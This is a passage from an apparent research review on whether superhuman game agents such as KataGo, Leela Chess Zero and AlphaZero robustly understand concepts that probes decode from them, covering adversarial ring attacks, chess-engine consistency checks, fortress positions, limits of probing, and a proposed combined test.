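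The experiment firmly establishes that information about the pawn suppresses the mate, but the explanation is weaker. The researchers suggest, for example, that the pawn makes White's queen look protected, so the network is less likely to move it. Acting directly on a feature linked to this protection raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. Most of the effect must therefore come from other mechanisms.

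This is a single position, and the study does not show that the mate was the top choice at an earlier layer, so it may not be a forgotten solution in Sandmann and colleagues' sense. Still, in both studies, which used different networks and methods, something defensive outweighed a winning attack. With search, the mistake should disappear almost at once, because a probability of 28.8% is enough for the search to try the mating move early, and Lc0 scores checkmates exactly, without using the network.

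### How this differs from KataGo's failure

In a typical forgotten puzzle, the network encodes the winning continuation, and its value head evaluates the position as winning once the first move has been played. The mistake lies in how the last layers select a move. Weakening a preference or searching a few dozen positions often corrects it.

KataGo's value head, by contrast, often fails to detect the danger until just before the capture, so searching a few moves ahead doesn't help. KataGo failed in all five positions that Wang and colleagues tested, even with a billion visits, whereas Lc0 solves 78.3% of its forgotten puzzles with only 32.

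The contrast is clearest for the two value heads. KataGo's policy head could conceivably have both problems, with a middle layer favouring the move that saves the ring and a later layer overriding it. Researchers could test this by reading the preferred move from every layer at KataGo's last chance to save the ring. If no layer ranked the saving move first, that would suggest the network had not found it.

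## Inconsistent and mistaken evaluations in strong chess engines

Search recovers nearly all the forgotten solutions that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), but strong chess engines also make mistakes that search does not correct. They sometimes give conflicting evaluations of positions that must be equally good, and they often misjudge positions where neither side can make progress. Stockfish makes such mistakes, and so do AlphaZero and Lc0, in which researchers have decoded chess concepts.

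### Contradictions as evidence of error

Humans usually can't tell whether a superhuman engine has evaluated a difficult position correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, get round this by comparing positions whose true values must be related. If the engine's evaluations break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. They used four checks:

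- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White changes only the colours.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the position is equally good before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The engine's evaluation should stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best.

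An evaluation v runs from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) for the side to move. For two positions s and s′, the first two checks require v(s) = v(s′). The last two require v(s) = −v(s′) because the turn passes to the opponent.

The main tests used Lc0 version 0.29 with 400 visits per position, which is enough for superhuman play. For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so to test board transformations they generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side. They also tested Stockfish 15.1, which had to examine about 81,000 positions per evaluation to match Lc0's strength.

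| Check | Lc0, gap above 0.1 | Lc0, gap above 0.5 | Stockfish, gap above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Position mirroring | 0.07% | Below 0.01% | 0.9% |

A gap of 0.5 is the difference between a certain draw and a position that is equally likely to be a win or a draw. Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning when it is confident but not certain, which inflates the gaps, so its higher rates don't show that it is less reliable.

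Lc0's low rate for mirroring may come from the way it receives the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Lc0 network whose input always shows the board from the side to move. If the older network used the same format, it would have received nearly identical numbers for the original and mirrored positions. In that case, the low rate would reflect the input format rather than anything the network learned about symmetry.

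### A rook move worth 68% or nothing

In one position from a master game, Lc0 gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance. Lc0 calculates the winning chance as

(v + 1 − d) / 2,

where v is the evaluation from Black's side and d is the probability of a draw. Before the move, v was therefore at least 0.36, and after it v was at most 0.

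Lc0's evaluation of a position is defined as the value of its best move, so both figures are estimates of how Black stands after the rook move, and they can't both be right. The figure more favorable to Black is wrong, because the rook move gives White a chance to checkmate.

Large gaps are rare. At a rate of 0.03%, an engine that makes 40 moves per game would recommend such a move in about 1% of games. More search makes them less common, but slowly. The share of recommended moves with a gap above 0.1 fell from 32.9% with one visit to 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. Engines in serious matches usually search with many more than 3,200 visits.

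Fluri and colleagues also searched for boards with large gaps. They started with random pawnless boards, kept those with the largest gaps, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. With Lc0 at 1,600 visits, 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards in three such searches had gaps above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random boards. The average rate therefore understates what an opponent could find, although no player had to reach these positions in a game.

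Searches in December 2026 found no repeat of these tests on newer chess engines. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies similar checks to language models.

The method also can't detect a mistake that an engine makes in both of the positions being compared. If an engine evaluates a completely blocked position as winning, it will probably evaluate the mirror image the same way.

### Blocked positions

A fortress is a setup that the weaker side can hold forever because the stronger side cannot break through. The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. White could also capture a rook with a pawn, but this would open the position and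 lose.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collected 53 positions of this general kind (the Penrose set), including variations on Penrose's. It also collected 15 other difficult puzzles, called the Challenge set. For the Penrose set, an engine had to search and then predict the result, with a loss counting as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.25 of the true result.

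The researchers trained their own AlphaZero. A full-scale version performed as well against Stockfish 8 as the published one and solved 45% of the Penrose set with 100 million simulations per position. A smaller version solved 41% with 1 million. Elsewhere, the paper gives 3.64% for the smaller version and doesn't explain the difference. That figure corresponds to two positions out of 55, but the set has 53, so it may come from an earlier version of the set.

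Stockfish 15 scored 57% with 20 minutes per position. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, scored 58%. Both scored lower than a program that called every position a draw, which would score 87% because 46 of the 53 positions are draws according to the listed solutions.

Small changes to a position can also change an engine's evaluation, even when they don't affect the result. Zahavy and colleagues checked the positions with a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program. It correctly evaluated Penrose's position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. A human who understands why one dark-squared bishop can't break through would know that a second one doesn't help.

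### Why search and self-play miss the draw

In a fortress, searching further mostly produces similar positions. The game is a draw if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but the search usually can't reach that far ahead, so it relies on evaluations that may all contain the same error.

The smaller AlphaZero misjudged Penrose's original position in two ways. Its value head predicted a win, apparently for White, and its search then predicted a loss. Simply counting pieces can't explain the first error, since Black has far more.

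Zahavy and colleagues suspected that AlphaZero's self-play had never produced such positions. They trained a version that started half its games from the puzzles, without showing it the solutions. This version solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the Challenge set. Adding positions from later in each Challenge puzzle and encouraging more varied moves raised the Challenge score to 94%, so part of the difficulty was that AlphaZero rarely tried the right sequence of moves. When some games also started partway towards the 50-move limit, the Penrose score reached 100%.

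These agents had trained on the positions they were tested on, so the researchers also ran a test on held-out positions. After a random split into 36 training and 17 test positions, AlphaZero solved 88% of the test set, only slightly more than the roughly 87% expected from always answering "draw".

In a harder test, the researchers held back all 17 versions of Penrose's original position from training. AlphaZero solved only two of them, although 31 of its 36 training positions were draws. Exactly two of the held-back positions are not draws, so AlphaZero may have solved those two and misjudged every draw. Like the retrained KataGo, it had learned to handle blocked positions similar to its training examples but had not learned the general idea.

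### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether a varied team would solve more puzzles than a single agent. They trained one network to play as ten players, with an extra input specifying which one. They trained player 0 only to win and gave each of the other nine a bonus for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate.

The table compares the full-scale agents, given 100 million simulations per position, with Stockfish 15, given 20 minutes. A rule chose which player's answer the team gave by comparing the players' searches. The "any player" column counts a puzzle as solved if at least one player solved it, which requires knowing the answer.

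| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's answer | Any player | Stockfish 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Hard Talkchess (about 200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The team's clearest gain was on the Talkchess puzzles, which computer-chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines. On the Penrose set, the team's answer solved only about two more positions than AlphaZero and was no better than player 0's. The results for AlphaZero and the team each come from a single training run. Diversity therefore seems to help with difficult puzzles in general, but there is little evidence that it fixes the problem with blocked positions.

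The team was also about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in games with 400 simulations per move when the researchers chose the best player for each opening based on its results in other games with that opening.

### Mistakes in games between top engines

Fortresses also occur in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Lc0 saved a lost position by building a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated the position as +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

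In a fortress position, a large Lc0-style network without search gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. A self-play network's judgment of a fortress can therefore be much better than a conventional engine's deep search. In another game, Lc0 trapped one of Stockfish's rooks and later won. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation did not turn negative until several moves after the rook was trapped.

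Current engines have probably improved. The release notes for Stockfish 18 describe it as significantly better at evaluating fortresses than earlier versions, but give no test results. The notes for Stockfish 19, the newest version found in December 2026, don't mention fortresses. Its developers trained it on positions rescored by a strong Lc0 network, so it may have inherited some of Lc0's judgment and some of its mistakes. Searches found no published results for either version on the Penrose set.

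Other weaknesses have less to do with blocked positions. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains computer-generated positions that often take Stockfish a long time to solve, probably because they have many pieces and therefore many lines of play. *Impartial Games* (2022) presents positions in which Lc0 struggles to find the winning move because that move depends on whether a number is odd or even.

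### Why chess engines may be harder to beat than KataGo

None of these failures is as severe as the cyclic attack, with which Wang and colleagues beat KataGo in 97% of full games. Searches in December 2026 found no published adversarial policy that beats a top chess engine in full games from the normal starting position. Monroe and colleagues report that Lc0 has won tournaments that included Stockfish, but it did so through general playing strength.

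The closest attempt appears in an early version, from 2020, of the study by Timbers and colleagues. Their adversary learned to exploit a chess version of AlphaZero trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. They suspect that it never beat the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. Even the fully trained AlphaZero was far weaker than the top engines, beating Stockfish only up to level 5. In Go, the same method succeeded at every level of search they tried, although the attack relied on how computers score dead stones.

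A curriculum like the one Wang's team used might have avoided this problem. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on Lc0, so attacks may have failed to succeed partly because few people have tried.

Draws probably make a difference too. Go games normally can't be drawn, because White's compensation for moving second includes a half point. KataGo's misjudgment of one ring can therefore turn a win into a loss. In chess, the weaker side usually gains only a draw from a fortress. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, an adversary that draws every game has not shown that the engine is exploitable.

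Search is also a better defence in chess than in Go. Monroe and colleagues use 20 as a conservative estimate of the average number of legal moves in a chess position, whereas a Go game begins with 361. A chess engine can therefore examine a larger share of continuations, and it can recognise checkmate without a network. These abilities protect it against many short traps, but not against fortresses, as the 11-billion-position search shows.

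Board size may matter too, because Wang's adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 and a chessboard is 8 by 8. Monroe and Chalmers also argue that distant pieces affect each other much more often in chess than in Go. A bishop can attack from the opposite corner in almost any game, so self-play gives a chess network constant practice with long-range connections. Large rings are rare in Go. No experiment has separated the effects of draws, search and board size.

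## What superhuman play and decodable concepts establish together

The case for trusting a superhuman agent's grasp of a concept has three steps:

1. The agent beats the best human players, so its judgments are usually good.
2. A probe can decode the concept from the agent's activations.
3. Therefore, the agent understands the concept robustly, even in rare or hostile positions.

The first two steps are stronger together than apart. A winning agent might rely on ideas that no human has, and a decodable concept might be a useless by-product. If an agent wins and the concept is decodable, it is reasonable to think that the agent judges the concept well in the positions it normally meets. But the step to robust understanding needs four more assumptions, and each has failed somewhere:

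| Assumption | A case where it failed |
| --- | --- |
| The probe detects the concept, not something that goes with it | In Tomlin and colleagues' study, the ordinary word "opponents" was easier to decode than "atari" |
| The network uses the information | Some channels in Leela Zero seemed to play out a ladder, but had no causal role in its judgment |
| The information is correct in rare positions | KataGo misjudges large rings |
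| The agent acts on correct information | Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), without search, rejects winning moves that its middle layers favour |

These failures come from different programs, so they don't directly refute the argument. ELF OpenGo is a closer counterexample. It is superhuman, and probes decoded four board patterns from its network almost perfectly, but people have since beaten it with ring attacks. A superhuman agent can therefore have a severe blind spot even when several concepts can be decoded from its network.

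But none of those four patterns is the safety of a ring, so ELF OpenGo doesn't show that an agent can fail on the same concept that a probe decodes. The best evidence of such a failure is Leela Zero's handling of ladders. Its policy head causally uses information about ladder breakers but misjudges many ladders of unusual length. Du studied the network without search, though, and search might correct some of those mistakes.

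### One position in 10,000

If 1 position in 10,000 contained a large ring, a test set of 30,000 would have about three. A probe for the safety of groups that was wrong on all three would have an accuracy 0.01 percentage points lower (3/30,000) than if it were right on all three.

Nobody would notice this loss. If the probe is right on about 95% of positions, its measured accuracy varies by about 0.13 points from one random test set to another, more than ten times the loss. The test set also has a 5% chance of containing no rings. For a graded concept, an error of three standard deviations on each ring would lower r² by only 0.0009.

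More generally, the error rate is

e = q · e_ring + (1 − q) · e_other,

where q is the share of positions with a large ring, and e_ring and e_other are the error rates with and without one. When q is 0.0001, even the worst possible value of e_ring adds only 0.0001.

An agent's results have the same weakness. Wu estimates that large rings that could be in danger arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo turned a win into a loss in every such game, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Between evenly matched players, that is less than one Elo point, and a match would need about a million games to detect it reliably. In games between similar programs, both sides may make the same mistake, which would make it even harder to detect.

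A high win rate therefore does little to make up for what a probe misses. Win rate and probe accuracy are both averages over similar kinds of position, and rings hardly affect either. An adversary raises q by building a ring in nearly every game, and doesn't need to change e_ring.

*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends that a probe's data include tests of a network's "corner cases", as software engineers do when they test a program. This would solve the problem of numbers, but researchers must first know which cases to include. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes a related limit, which is that researchers have to choose a property before they can probe for it. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for more than 200 concepts, all of which people had already thought of. Before the attack on KataGo, few people would have thought to include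 the safety of large rings in a list of concepts for Go.

### Lessons from probing language models

Most research on the limits of probes concerns networks that process language. In a typical study, a probe predicts a word's part of speech from the network's activations.

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained probes to predict it, which they could do only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised most of its answers.

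This control is hard to apply to chess because whole positions, unlike words, rarely repeat. Belinkov notes a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a large gap between the real and random scores as a sign that the network encodes the property. The gap is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network needs the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still decoded tense with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses.

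Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started training with. When they started with random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. But even in an artificial task where a letter appeared at random, the network kept enough information for a probe to detect the letter well above chance. A game network could easily do the same, since its input contains the whole board and each layer adds to the previous layer's output.

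Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing information from BERT, a network that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common answer. For a direction w of length 1, each removal replaces the activations h with

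h′ = h − (w · h) w.

They also removed the same number of random directions, to check whether any damage came from losing the property or just from losing directions:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
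| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's word predictions depend on the information about parts of speech in its last layer, but not on the information about phrases there. To erase grammatical relations, the researchers had to remove 738 directions, so many that removing random directions instead did almost as much damage. Across the six properties in the study, the probes' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the predictions depended on the property.

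The phrase result doesn't show that BERT never uses phrases, since it may have used them in earlier layers. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase information slightly hurt its predictions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Even so, nobody has run a comparable test on the concepts decoded from AlphaZero, and some of them could be like BERT's phrase boundaries.

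Recent work raises a different problem. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that two probes can be equally accurate although one also responds to something irrelevant. In Go, let T be 1 if a group is alive and 0 if it is dead, and let N be 1 if the group is a ring and 0 if it isn't. Compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5 N.

Both scores rank every living group above every dead one, so both have a perfect AUC. But closing a ring raises s₂ by half the gap between living and dead groups, even when the group's safety hasn't changed.

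Klein found this pattern in probes for opinions in restaurant reviews. The probes were meant to detect opinions of the service, but in most of their training reviews, the opinions of service and food matched. On one language model, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service scores of probes with nearly equal accuracy by 54% to 83% of the usual gap between good and bad service. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when opinions of food and service were uncorrelated in the training data.

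Large rings are often alive in ordinary games, so a future probe of KataGo trained on those games could learn to classify rings as alive regardless of how KataGo's network evaluates them. If the probe then misclassified dead rings, the error might come from the probe rather than the network.

Looking at which parts of the network a probe relies on doesn't show what drives the network's behaviour either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour, and telling them apart required intervening on the features.

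### Chess models that researchers both probed and attacked

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) probed and attacked the same networks. They trained 24 models to predict the next chess move from only the list of previous moves. The models use no search and were not trained to win, so they are not superhuman agents. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the models had learned the rules well enough to always choose a legal move.

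The adversary played White and made only legal moves. At each turn, it chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded if the model then chose an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. Each model played from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games.

The researchers also trained a linear probe to decode the piece on every square from the last layer. For half the models, they trained the probe after the model was finished. For the other half, they trained the two together, hoping that this would make the model keep better track of the board. These are the results for two models that learned from 10 million random games:

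| | Probe trained afterwards | Probe trained with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal moves in ordinary test games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Squares decoded correctly | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Success of the strongest attack | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Share of games with a forced illegal move | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Success of random legal moves | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| Success of an attack aimed at the probe | 54.1% | 52.8% |

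Training the model and the probe together made the board almost perfectly decodable but did nothing to protect the model. An attack that chose moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible was less effective than random moves. If the model relied on the board that the probe decodes, this attack should have worked.

More than half of the attack's 97% success rate comes from models falsely predicting that the game had ended. Many of the models became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Illegal moves are a cleaner measure. At an error rate of 0.14% per move, a model that makes 50 moves would play an illegal one in about 7% of games. The first model's rate was close to this against random opposition, at 9.3%, but rose to 44.5% against the strongest attack.

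Models trained on human games looked safer at first. The strongest attack on a model trained on 16 million human games succeeded in about 39% of games, but this rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had seemed reliable because its moves kept leading games towards familiar positions. The highest share of legal moves in ordinary games among all 24 models was 99.98%, but none of the models had fully learned the rules.

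The failures resemble Lc0's forgotten puzzles in one respect. When the attack aimed at the probe forced an illegal move from the jointly trained model, the move would have been legal on the decoded board only 5.1% of the time. (The paper's main text describes this figure the opposite way, but its table caption and conclusion support this reading.) So the last layer usually contained enough correct information to rule out the move, but the model played it anyway.

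Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the models' predictions. They also found that the changes to the last layer that would improve the probe were almost unrelated to those that would improve the choice of move. But they didn't edit the activations, and they probed only the last layer, so earlier layers may still have used information about the board to prepare the move. As they note, others have reported causal links between decoded boards and moves in models trained on Othello.

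The results show that a network can perform almost perfectly in ordinary games, contain an almost perfectly decodable representation of the board, and still fail often against an opponent that looks for its mistakes. They don't measure how often AlphaZero or KataGo makes mistakes, since the rules of the game already prevent those programs from playing illegal moves.

### Illusions, performance and competence

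People make systematic mistakes too. Two lines of equal length look unequal if the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. We don't take this as evidence that people don't understand length. KataGo's misjudgment of rings might similarly be an illusion in a program that otherwise understands liberties and safety.

But people who see an illusion can measure the lines and act on the result. KataGo's closest equivalent to measuring is search, which can fail to correct the mistake even with a billion visits because it relies on the same value head. Lc0's forgotten puzzles are more like illusions, since a short search solves most of them.

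Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a machine's strange mistakes reflect a deep difference from people and when they are only superficial. The answer depends on cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is how that ability shows on a particular occasion. For example, a child may understand a story but fail a test about it because the instructions are too complicated.

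The same thing happens with language models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested abilities such as analogical reasoning and judging grammar in more and less demanding formats. Models scored lower in the more demanding formats, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also argues that one failure rarely rules out an ability, because something else may better explain the failure.

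The usual explanations of this kind don't work well for rings. KataGo was playing Go under rules it had trained on, with the whole board as input. Extra search did not reliably remove its mistake, which counts against the suggestion in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that limits on how much a model can compute may hide its competence. The size of the group isn't the obstacle either, because breaking the loop was enough to remove the mistake in Wu's edited positions.

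The first attack on KataGo got it to pass too early, and this mistake is more plausibly a failure of performance. A little search stopped the attack, which suggests that KataGo could work out the right move but didn't without search.

The distinction also weakens the case for understanding. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a model can score well by using shallow shortcuts. Winning ordinary games therefore no more proves that KataGo has a concept than losing to a ring attack proves that it lacks one.

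Another objection is that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For rings, however, people do meet the standard, since the adversary that beats KataGo plays only at a novice level against them.

The comparison is still uneven because nobody can train an adversary through a million games against a frozen copy of a person. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post, readers discussed what would happen if someone could do this with a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The post's author expected the adversary to find weaknesses, but only ones that another top player could exploit. This seems plausible but is a guess, and people may have strange weaknesses that no opponent has had the chance to discover.

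Finally, an adversary exploits only the weaknesses it happens to find, so its win rate is a poor measure of how much an agent understands. KataGo's losses therefore don't show that it has no understanding of groups, but they still count against the claim that its understanding is robust, because that claim covers rare positions too.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

Much of this disagreement comes from treating understanding as something an agent either has or lacks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes an account that allows for degrees. On this account, a system understands a property if it meets three conditions:

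- It contains an internal model that captures real regularities in its subject.
- Stable links connect the parts of this model to the things they stand for.
- The model supports reliable predictions.

A regularity is real, in this sense, if a short description of it compresses the data and predicts much better than chance. A system has a high degree of understanding if a compact model lets it predict well in a wide range of conditions, and no understanding if it only memorises its training examples, because then it has compressed nothing.

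KataGo probably meets these conditions to a considerable degree for the safety of groups. It evaluates large groups well in games it has never seen, which it could not do by memorising positions. But it fails when groups form rings, so it understands group safety only in some situations.

Freeborn also suggests that neural networks' understanding is typically "fractured", made up of many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. Leela Zero fits this description, since it seems to have learned the same ladder rule separately for each diagonal direction. KataGo does too, since retraining taught it to handle many kinds of ring, but it did not become reliable on others that people would treat the same way.

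If understanding comes in degrees, we still have to decide how to weigh different conditions. If we weigh positions by how often they occur, KataGo's understanding of safety is nearly complete, because rings are so rare. If we give each kind of group equal weight, the gap in its understanding is much larger. Someone who uses KataGo to review amateur games could reasonably prefer the first measure. Someone who expects hostile opponents needs to know about the worst case, because the frequency of rings in ordinary games hardly matters when an opponent can choose the position.

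### Do capable systems converge on human concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts, including those that people use, because the world itself favours them. The probes of AlphaZero seem to support it, since AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without seeing human games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo counts against it. (The title uses "superhuman" in a stricter sense than usual, to mean that no human can reliably beat the program.)

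The post's author was "utterly certain" that strong Go programs would have robustly learned liberties and the difference between living and dead groups, because Go is a simple game and these are among its basic concepts. KataGo instead learned something similar that worked in training but failed under attack. Readers drew different conclusions:

- One thought the failure was a serious problem for the hypothesis. If a concept is natural, learners should settle on that concept and not on a slightly corrupted version of it. KataGo seems to have settled on a version of liberties that agrees with the real one almost everywhere.
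- Another thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that making the network more robust would bring it closer. On this view, whether a system fully converges depends on how people design and train it.
- A third saw the attack as a further step in the same process, this time with the adversary learning the patterns in KataGo's errors.

Another reply is that the human concept may not be the simplest. Counting each liberty once is mathematically more elegant, but the running total that may mislead KataGo on rings is easier to compute. Ordinary games rarely show which method is right, so a network could learn whichever is slightly easier to learn.

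Other programs apparently converged on the same mistake as KataGo. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also misjudge rings, and in the same thread a member of Wang's team cites a video in which the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy do too. This agreement suggests that similar networks trained in similar ways learn similar concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts are the ones humans use.

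KataGo is therefore good evidence against the strong claim that capable systems always converge exactly on human concepts. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that they converge on concepts that agree with ours in common situations. The weaker claim also helps explain the results, because a concept that agrees with ours in nearly every ordinary position will be easy to decode and useful for winning, even if it is wrong for rings.

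According to the post, the size of the problem would depend on whether KataGo had one or two errors that training could remove, or whether new attacks would keep appearing. The later retraining experiments suggest that new attacks would keep appearing, although KataGo became harder to beat.

### A combined test

A stronger test of robust understanding would apply probes, interventions and attacks to the same concept in the same agent, such as the safety of rings in KataGo. KataGo is a natural choice because anyone can download its networks and researchers already know how to attack it.

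The first step is to train an adversary against the agent and collect positions from the games the adversary wins, especially positions where the agent has its last chance to save the ring. Adding hand-built rings keeps the test from depending on one adversary's habits. These positions supply corner cases that a random sample of games would miss.

The second step is to build pairs of boards that differ by one stone. In some pairs, that stone should change whether the group is alive but not whether it is a ring, and in others it should open or close the ring without changing whether the group is alive. The boards should include equal numbers of living rings, dead rings, living groups that aren't rings, and dead groups that aren't rings. With 400 boards of each kind, the standard error of a probe's accuracy on dead rings would be at most 2.5 percentage points. The earlier random sample contained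 only three rings of any kind.

**3. Probe, and compare the results with the agent's play.** One probe should train on ordinary games and another on the balanced boards. If only the first fails on dead rings, the failure probably comes from the correlation between rings and safety in its training data. The researchers should report the accuracy for each kind of board separately, since an average could hide a failure on dead rings. The main outcomes would be:

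| Balanced probe on dead rings | Agent's play | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | The agent may have the concept and use it |
| Right | Wrong | The network has the information but doesn't act on it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The network misjudges the ring, or stores the information in a form the probe can't read |
| Wrong | Right | Search finds the move, or the network uses something the probe missed |

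The fourth step is to intervene by copying the relevant activations from the board where the ring is alive into a run on the board where it is dead, and then doing the reverse. If the network uses the information in these activations, its forecast and preferred move should change in the expected direction. Copying or removing random directions of the same size provides a control. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a way to trace a probe's score in a language model back to the features that produce it. A similar method might locate the layer where the error about rings begins.

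The fifth step is to retrain the agent on some kinds of ring, holding out others such as rings with a large eye, and then repeat the probes and interventions on the held-out kinds. An agent that has learned the general concept should improve on both, so if it improves only on the kinds it trained on, it has probably learned a separate fix for each kind.

The sixth step is to train new adversaries against the retrained agent, some of them from scratch. This step is likely to need by far the most compute, since a linear probe takes little to fit.

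Nobody has published such a test for rings. Even an agent that passed could have undiscovered weaknesses. If it made no mistakes in 3,000 independently chosen ring positions, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on positions chosen in the same way was below 0.1%. But that bound wouldn't apply to positions chosen by an adversary, which could search for the ones the agent gets wrong. A failed attack would also be weak evidence of robustness if the adversary had got stuck, as some probably did in the nine rounds of retraining.
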